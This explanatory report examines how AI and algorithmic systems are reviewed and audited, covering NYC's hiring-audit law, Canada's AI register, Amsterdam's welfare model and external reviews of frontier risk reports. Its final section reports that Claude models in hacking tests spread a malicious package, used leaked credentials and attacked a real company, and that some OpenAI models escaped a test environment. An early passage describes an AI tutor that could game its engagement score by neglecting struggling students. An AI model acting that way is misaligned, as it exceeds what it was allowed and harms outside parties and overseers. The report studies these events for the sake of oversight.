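In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six large ones and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported every project. One of the large projects was an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged. The reviewers pointed out that the software could improve its score by concentrating on students who were unlikely to drop out, which would leave behind the ones who most needed help. The applicants agreed to consult experts in educational equality and to test the tutor with different groups of students. After reviewers asked whether schools would use the tutor to replace teachers, the applicants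 also committed to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

Afterwards, 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced their project's design. But only 23 of the 35 lead researchers on the small projects replied, and if the review influenced none of the others, the share would be about 37 per cent. There was no comparison group, and some people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Even so, influencing a third or more of projects is a lot for a process that needs only a short statement and a few readers.

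The survey doesn't show whether the changes prevented harm or whether the researchers kept their promises. Stanford kept the scheme going, and in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues draw on five years of running it to recommend that the main US science funder encourage similar reflection in its own grants.

### Reviews of frontier developers' risk reports

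Some companies that build the most capable AI models now ask outsiders to review their reports on the models' dangers. In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the work they were given. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it, as did a separate team inside the company. Both agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence behind it. Reviewers who could only approve or reject the report could not have expressed these doubts, which were more useful to readers than the agreement.

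Readers of a finished report can't easily tell what a reviewer changed, because the company may have corrected the worst mistakes in earlier drafts. Publishing a short list of the reviewer's objections, with the company's response to each, would show what changed without disclosing anything sensitive about the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes stricter rules for this young industry. Payment should not depend on the result, and the field should stop relying on direct payment from audited companies before it grows much bigger. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. The rules would be looser for people who recently worked there, because a long ban could exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. They could do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads. That seems a sensible tradeoff, because former employees may know where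 problems are likely to be.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

US bills drafted in 2026 take different positions on whether AI evaluators should need a licence. The argument for licensing is that without it, a company could hire anyone willing to approve its model, and the public would struggle to tell good evaluators from bad ones. A licensed evaluator also risks losing the licence by reporting dishonestly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that better-paid auditors in Gujarat may have reported more honestly because losing their certification would have cost them more.

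The argument against licensing evaluators is that nobody has settled what a competent AI evaluation involves, so a licensing body might write today's methods into law. Licensing could also reduce the already small supply of evaluators. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 UK government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance services, of which only 84 specialised in them. A government that issues licences can also refuse them to evaluators whose findings it dislikes.

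Gujarat's experience suggests that a licence alone would not be enough. Its auditors already needed certification, had to renew it every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. A firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The 29 per cent rate of false compliance arose under those rules. A licence would probably be more useful if the licensing body regularly repeated some of the evaluators' tests, and if only evaluations that satisfy a legal duty required one. Academics and journalists could then keep testing systems and publishing their findings without a licence.

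### Appointment, pay, access and publication

The strongest evidence supports having someone other than the body under review choose and pay the reviewers, as long as somebody also rechecks a sample of their work. The Gujarat study is the only randomised experiment here that measured how a change in auditing affected the harm itself. It doesn't show that changing only who appoints reviewers, or only how they are paid, would work. A government that can afford only some of these changes should probably keep the rechecks, because without them it couldn't tell whether the others had worked.

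The evidence that access helps reviewers comes from studies with weaker designs, but it is consistent. Eticas could compare the child-welfare model's target with its purpose, and test its results for different groups, because it had the data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was refused access. Full access isn't always necessary. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found contaminated training data in a system for predicting teenage pregnancy without it, but they needed the system's published method to do so.

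Most of the evidence for publishing audits comes from individual cases. Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when patients are deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were right 68 per cent of the time for men and 39 per cent for women. The Inter-American Development Bank published that audit, so any hospital considering the system can read the figures, whereas families scored by the child-welfare model have no such report.

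Galdon Clavell and Magaard also point to medicine, where journals began in 2005 to refuse trials that had not been publicly registered. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 per cent to 8 per cent after registration became mandatory. Other things changed over the same years, and registering a plan in advance differs from publishing a review afterwards. Still, a fall that large suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise. AI reviewers could guard against the same habit by asking builders to publish their planned tests before running them.

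## How findings lead to decisions, publication and enforcement

A system can launch unchanged even after a reviewer finds a serious fault. The outcome depends on whether someone with the power to delay the launch has to read the finding, whether that person has to give a reason for ignoring it, and whether anyone checks afterwards.

| Rule | Who decides on the launch | Reason owed for ignoring a finding | What the public sees | Who checks |
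|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A senior official, or the Treasury Board at Level IV | Yes, in a written response to the peer review | The assessment, and the review or a summary of it | The Treasury Board |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | The deployer | None | For most public bodies, a summary in an EU database | The national market surveillance authority |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An agency official who accepts the remaining risk | Only for waiving a required practice | A yearly list of the agency's AI systems | The White House budget office |
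| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | None | A summary of a bias audit | A city department |

None of these rules sets an error rate, or a gap between groups, that would block a launch. In the Canadian and US federal governments, the official who signs off decides whether a finding should block a launch. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, requires no approval and relies on employers to publish their audit results. Researchers and state auditors have both studied what happened under the law, so it is a good test of whether publication is enough.

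### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences in its results by sex and race, including combinations such as Black women. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, and violations carry a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day.

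This is narrower than an impact assessment. The auditor looks for one kind of harm with one measure and doesn't have to consider age or disability.

An employer can keep using a tool no matter how badly it does in the audit. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law was supposed to work through job seekers, who would avoid employers with biased tools and so give employers and vendors a reason to make the tools fairer. But candidates can insist on a human alternative only if another law, such as a disability law, gives them that right, so most people can avoid the tool only by not applying for the job.

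### What the bias audits measure

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. This is exactly the cut-off in the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb for discrimination.

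If a tool gives candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading, because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which means parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them are men, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview.

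Missing data is another problem, since many applicants don't state their sex or race. In the example below, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 men and 420 women advance. Another 400 people don't state their sex, and 100 of them advance.

| What the auditor assumes about the 400 | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| All are women | 50% | 37% | 0.74 |
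| All are men | 43% | 42% | 0.98 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule if the auditor leaves these people out, but if they were counted, its ratio could be well above or well below the threshold. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They conclude that the tools could often breach the four-fifths rule once missing data is taken into account. They also criticise audits that pool data in unclear ways or use test data in place of real applications. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on this subject, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the conclusion.

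### Why few employers posted an audit

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law's scope.

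Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 51 per cent of the weight and an interview 49 per cent is covered, but one that uses the same software and weights the two equally is not. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes companies that avoided audits early on by arguing that human involvement put their tools out of scope.

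An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, believe its tool is exempt, have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count only the employers that comply.

Publishing a bad result can also be riskier than publishing nothing. If an audit costs $10,000 and posting a poor result adds a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a discrimination lawsuit, complying costs the employer $30,000 on average. The city could fine the employer at most $1,500 a day for one violation, or $547,500 over a year. Ignoring the law is therefore cheaper unless the chance of paying that maximum is above 30,000/547,500, or about 5.5 per cent. If the likely fine is smaller, the chance of paying it must be higher for complying to be cheaper.

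The published results fit this explanation. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent were above 0.8. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below that level, so the researchers reasoned that employers were more likely to post favourable audits and withhold the rest. A more hopeful explanation, which an outsider can't distinguish from the first, is that some employers dropped or repaired a tool after a bad audit and had no unfavourable result left to post.

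Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. So a duty to publish can influence a decision before there is any finding to publish. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the human recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased, and employers don't have to publish audits of them.

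Even the audits that employers posted were hard to use. The city keeps no central collection, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. One report disappeared before the team finished checking its data, so they had to leave it out.

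### The state's audit of the city

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. Mayuga also said that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

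Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The small number of complaints turned out to be a poor measure of how many people had grounds to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and that 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Operators told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If operators misdirected real calls at the same rate, DCWP heard from only a quarter of the people who rang. Most rejected applicants would never have rung, because they could not have known that a tool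 had scored them unfairly.

DCWP had also looked at 32 companies that had published audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help.

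The figure of 17 counts possible violations, and one company could account for several. It doesn't measure how common violations are among employers in general. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU, so all of them had at least posted something. Neither review covered employers that posted nothing, and those most likely to be breaking the law are in that group.

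Wright and colleagues had thought that DCWP lacked the power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely tried it. Anyone copying the law may therefore need staff and expertise more than new legal powers.

### What has changed in New York since the audit

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations, to find out why so few people complain, or to set up a process for detecting violations without a complaint. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first argument is weak, because a department that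 waits for complaints and loses most of them would have little evidence either way.

The department now has more money and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, says the department has gained staff and a research and analytics division. It lists automated decisions among the department's priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws against harms from AI. No case under Local Law 144 appears to have followed yet.

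The council has been more active on the city's own systems. In November 2025 it passed the GUARD Act, a package that includes an oversight office and a public directory of the AI systems the office has reviewed (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* allows the office to receive complaints, take corrective action and report its assessments to the council and the mayor. Those powers address much of what Local Law 144 lacks, but they apply only to city agencies. The office will also need a reliable list of systems to review. In August, City & State (2026) reported that a state audit had found that the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

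*NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), introduced in May, would create a similar office inside DCWP for complaints about companies' use of AI. The office would run an online portal through which complaints could bypass the helpline. The bill was still in committee in June.

Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out the compulsory audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell people about the tools they use. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Because testing can help the employer's defence in Connecticut, while a published audit in New York can help someone sue, a cautious lawyer has more reason to recommend testing in Connecticut. But the public may not see the results unless someone sues.

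### Canada's published assessments and its AI register

Canada requires a department to publish its assessment before launch, but the department itself initially decides whether the directive applies. Kaye counted 22 assessments in August 2024, which seemed a small number for a national government more than four years after the requirement began.

In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. The ratio of 22 to 409, about 5 per cent, isn't a compliance rate. The two counts are 15 months apart, and some systems on the register are still in development. Many of the registered systems need no assessment because they don't make or support a decision about anyone.

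The register's information on users doesn't solve the problem. Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, but they can't all be excluded when looking for assessments. A fraud score that only officials see is an internal tool, yet it can hold up someone's benefit payment, so a department would have to assess it.

The government could resolve this by adding two fields to each register entry: whether the directive applies, with a reason if it doesn't, and a link to the assessment. Das and colleagues describe fields for a system's users, data sources, developer and vendor, but neither of these. They also found that the register obscures how much officials rely on their own judgement, what training they need, and how they deal with uncertain results. Until the register shows whether the directive applies, Canada has its own version of null compliance, because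 an outsider who finds no assessment for a system can't tell whether the department broke the rule or the rule didn't apply.

### Whether a published assessment answers the people affected

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort overseas applications for visitor visas by complexity. It can automatically find a routine applicant eligible, but it can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision. The department published its impact assessment and the National Research Council's peer review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

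The documents are useful to a specialist. The reviewers explained that the model was a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a result. They praised its transparency but also recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because the alternatives would be harder to explain. The main benefit of requiring a written response is that readers can judge whether such a reason is good. This one probably was, since officials need to be able to defend a decision about someone's visa.

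An applicant would learn much less. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. The assessment describes bias tests, audit trails and data quality checks, but repeatedly notes that the supporting documents aren't public. It gives little detail about which facts make an application complex, or how the group an applicant is sorted into affects what happens next.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums. About 5 per cent were on topics specific to visitor visas, where people tried to work out answers from each other's cases. One person asked why an officer had refused a friend for insufficient finances when the friend had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada. Others tracked the official processing time as it rose from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when the baby came, and worried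 that a second refusal would hurt their chances later.

The assessment puts the system at Level II overall, but rates its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department justified this rating by saying that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive decisions, and follows the law. None of these reasons addresses waiting time, which a sorting system affects most directly. If the software speeds up routine cases, officers may have more time for complicated ones, or the complicated ones may fall further behind.

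Which of these happened can't be determined from the posts, because they come from a small, self-selected group and delays have many causes besides software. Officers made the refusals, and many of the questions were about visa policy, such as how much money applicants need in the bank, which an impact assessment would not answer. Das and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the published documents don't answer applicants' questions, but they did not measure how the software affected applicants.

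The department could answer the question about waiting by publishing the median wait and refusal rate for each group and each country of application, from before and after it introduced the software. Applicants would learn far more from these figures than from another completed checklist. Publishing them would not reveal the sorting rules, which some applicants might exploit.

### Compliance in the Netherlands and the US government

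The Netherlands Court of Audit, an outside body that examines government spending and services, also checks the government's algorithms. In 2022 it tested nine of them against a set of basic requirements, and only three met them all. In 2024 it surveyed 70 public organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5 per cent were in the public algorithm register.

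The second study relied on organisations' own reports, and many of the systems were experiments or harmless office tools. Registration wasn't yet a legal duty. But the Court of Audit asked about systems whether or not they had a published assessment, so it could report a rate of missing assessments, which researchers in Canada and New York couldn't. The court reports to parliament and can't order an agency to stop using a system.

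US agencies have gained time to assess high-risk AI because the deadlines have moved. A White House memorandum of March 2024 gave them until December 2024 to test and assess AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies identified more than 200 such systems that year, and the budget office granted extensions of up to a year for most of them. In April 2025 a new memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the earlier one and gave agencies another year. A system that had an extension and was also covered by the new memorandum could run without the required testing and assessment for 16 months past the original deadline without its agency breaking any rule.

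Waivers attract more criticism than deadline extensions, but each waiver needs a written reason. An extension applies to every system, and nobody has to explain why a particular one is safe to run without an assessment. The EU's postponement of Article 27 has the same defect.

### Whether assessments become paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights law and described "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation sets up policies and offices that appear to comply with the law but may change little about how it treats people. She also found that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment. AI assessments could become symbolic in the same way. An agency accused of harming claimants could point to its completed questionnaire, and a court might be reassured without asking what the agency did about the answers.

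Employers in New York could post an audit without changing their practices, and the department responsible for enforcement found almost nothing wrong with the audits it read. Canada's immigration department could rate the effects of its visa software as minimal without publishing anything about waiting times.

Scrutiny also changed decisions in some cases, including the West Midlands violence model, the Stanford research projects, San José's tent detection and Amsterdam's welfare model. In most of these cases, the people running the project risked consequences such as delayed funding or public anger if they ignored the criticism. The West Midlands police committee could only advise, but the force knew it would have to face the same members again.

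These examples don't show how often assessments work, because people tend to write about the striking ones. But anyone who judged the process by published assessments would underrate it, because the most successful ones, which lead an organization to abandon a system, may be missing. A Canadian department publishes the final version of its assessment shortly before launch, so if it abandons a project because of what the first version revealed, it may have nothing to publish. The same is true of a New York employer that drops a tool after a bad audit.

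Governments could cheaply show whether assessments change projects by having agencies report which projects they dropped or substantially changed after an assessment, with a sentence explaining why. They could also publish the first version of each assessment next to the final one. If the two versions are nearly identical in case after case, and no agency ever reports dropping a project, it would be hard to deny that the assessments are just paperwork. An agency might exaggerate its changes to look responsible, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the reports against the project files.

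## What appears only once the system is in use

Some harms depend on how staff respond to a system, who applies after it launches, and what else the organisation starts using it for. Even a careful assessment before launch can miss these. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a welfare model the city cancelled in 2023, is an unusually well-documented example. The city followed most of the usual advice on assessment, then gave journalists its code and documents and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

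### Smart Check from design to cancellation

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. The caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

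The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how each variable affects a score.

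The city then chose to define fair treatment as an equal "false positive share" across groups. This is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The wrongful-flag rate divides the same number by only the people in the group with nothing wrong in their case. Figures for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of the journalists' investigation, show that the choice between these measures made a big difference.

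| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

By the city's measure, the model was 29 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Among applicants with nothing wrong in their case, it was 70 per cent more likely to do so. The second figure is higher because it excludes applicants classed in the records as worth investigating, who made up about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch group and 47 per cent of the Dutch group. The non-Dutch group's wrongful flags are therefore divided by a smaller share of its applicants. The city's aim of spreading needless investigations evenly across groups was reasonable, but an honest foreign applicant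 would care more about how often the model flags people who have done nothing wrong.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and in response to its comments they used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", but the city continued it. The council argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

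In May 2022, analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

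The analysts tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which changes how much the model learns from each past case. Among applications worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the rest. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

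Reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city didn't notice because it hadn't included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants in general could still leave migrant women worse off.

In the live pilot, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The Municipality of Amsterdam says the pilot ran from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, the opposite of the first test. The model also led to more investigations, and its flags were right about as often as caseworkers' had been.

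The project manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What each stage caught

| Stage | Problems found | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Variables that could introduce bias, such as age; the council's objection to the whole project | The actual size and direction of any bias |
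| Testing without consequences | Bias against foreign nationals and men; bias among caseworkers | The gap for parents; too many flags |
| Live pilot | Bias against women and Dutch nationals; more investigations; no better results than caseworkers | The cause of the reversed bias |

The city could probably have predicted some of the extra investigations without a pilot. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of applications that deserve investigation and 30 per cent of the rest. If half of all applications deserve investigation, the model flags 55 per cent of all applications, and 73 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 7 per cent deserve it, the model still flags 34 per cent, but only 17 per cent of its flags are correct. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this mismatch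 led the city to set the threshold for a flag too low, which would have been easy to fix.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. The women's rate would be 22 per cent higher, but the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which isn't statistically significant. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors and significant. The city was still right not to assume that the model was fair, because it couldn't rule out discrimination and every wrong flag affected a real applicant.

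Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test is a partial counterexample, because it detected bias before the model had affected anyone. Testing the reweighted model in the same way on new applications might have revealed the reversal too.

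The Participation Council's objection, by contrast, didn't depend on any test result. The council would probably have opposed even an accurate and unbiased model, so the pilot's failure doesn't show whether the council was right about proportionality. But it had raised that question, which none of the later tests could resolve, before the city spent much of the money.

After the cancellation, the city went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

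### How staff change a system's effects

Officials can correct a model's mistakes or let them through. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1,000 honest claimants a year. If officials recognise 90 per cent of these mistakes, they wrongly refuse 100 people. If a growing backlog leaves them less time and they recognise only 70 per cent, they wrongly refuse 300. The model's wrongful-flag rate hasn't changed, so a test of the model alone would not show that wrongful refusals had tripled.

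People often trust a machine's advice too readily, which is called automation bias. Amsterdam prepared for it with training and work instructions, and planned for two employees to examine a flagged application before a third made the final decision. Extra reviewers help less if each assumes the previous one checked properly. DWP doesn't tell officials which cases its Advances model referred. This should reduce deference to the model unless officials can guess which cases it referred, for example because most of their queue comes from it.

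Staff can also learn to ignore a system. When researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, about seven in eight alerts were false. A nurse who has responded to several false alarms may be slow to respond to the next one, so even a correct and timely alert might not help the patient.

An agency can look for both problems by recording how often officials overrule a system. But a low rate could mean either that the model is excellent or that nobody is really checking. The agency can find out which by having experienced staff recheck some of the decisions blind.

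### When decisions become training data

An agency that retrains a model on the model's own results can make a small bias worse. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 50 people with a serious error in their application. A poor model sends 400 people from Group A and 200 from Group B to investigators, and within each group it picks them no better than chance. Investigators find 20 errors in Group A and 10 in Group B. If the agency retrains the model on these records and treats everyone who wasn't investigated as error-free, Group A appears twice as risky, although both groups have the same error rate. The new model may then flag more people from Group A, which would produce more records of errors there.

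Testing the model against the same records wouldn't expose the problem. The agency would need to check a random sample of the people the model didn't flag and estimate each group's true error rate from both flagged and unflagged cases. The drawback is that it would be investigating people it has no reason to suspect. If an investigation can include a home visit, as in Amsterdam, the agency should limit these random checks to documents it already holds.

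### An employment agency over five years

Results can also change because different people apply or because fewer places are available. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) measured such a change at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Its analysts use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

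Overall, the process seemed fair to women, who made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. Gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Middle salary | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| High salary | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
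| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. They may not have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but the agency doesn't record when they do.

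The gap between men's and women's overall shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of all candidates who were shortlisted fell from about 18 to 9 per cent, which would have halved the gap even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. If there were equal numbers of men and women, women's rate would have been about 69 per cent of men's in 2017 and 87 per cent in 2022. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would therefore have found a problem in 2017 but not in 2022.

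Nobody documented a deliberate change that would explain the improvement. Galdón-Clavell suggests that more people were competing for each vacancy, but can't tell whether the process became fairer or the mix of candidates changed. The data doesn't cover skills or experience, and 24 per cent of records omit the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring between audits. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the study, could gain business if this were required, but the figures are still a good argument for it, because a single audit would have been misleading about the other years.

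### Software updates and new uses

TalentClue's vendor does not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, so Barcelona Activa would struggle to notice an update that changed who appeared in its searches. Even small technical changes can have large effects, as when a different image format made the kidney model useless at the Toronto hospital. A deployer's contract could require the vendor to announce updates in advance and keep the old version running long enough to compare both on the same cases.

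The deployer can also change what a system does to people without altering the software. San José's cameras captured both potholes and tents, so a city that had assessed their use only for road maintenance could later search the same images for people living in vehicles. A benefits agency might take a fraud score designed for small advances and use it to decide which housing payments to hold back, where a delay could lead to a family losing its home. Each new use may seem too minor to need another assessment, even if the combined effect is large.

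### Agents without a fixed use

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or email. General-purpose agents are hard to assess because each new instruction from a user can give them a different task. A council might assess an agent for scheduling meetings, and a week later an employee might ask it to sort complaints from tenants. That task affects different people, and a mistake could leave someone without heating. Article 27 requires a deployer to describe the process, the people affected and the specific harms, but for such an agent these could change every day.

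Testing covers only a small part of what an agent could do. An agent that chooses from ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, and agents can work for hours, taking many more than five steps.

In 2026 some agents damaged real systems while their developers were still testing them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. In each one, Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. On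 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Testing a system that can act on the outside world can itself cause harm, though assessors usually treat testing as safe. The test therefore needs its own assessment, including a check that the barriers around it work.

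Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The problem was easy to measure once the company knew what to look for. Anthropic thinks no one yet knows how to build tests that reliably reveal every failure before deployment.

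Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release may also have contributed. It had trained two, one with extra training on respecting boundaries. The version without that training did slightly worse on behavioural tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the version without it and now believes that leaving out the training was a mistake. A benefits agency could make the same error by treating a small, uncertain increase in wrongful flags as no increase.

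These incidents don't show how an office agent would behave. The models had instructions to hack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and METR is investigating independently.

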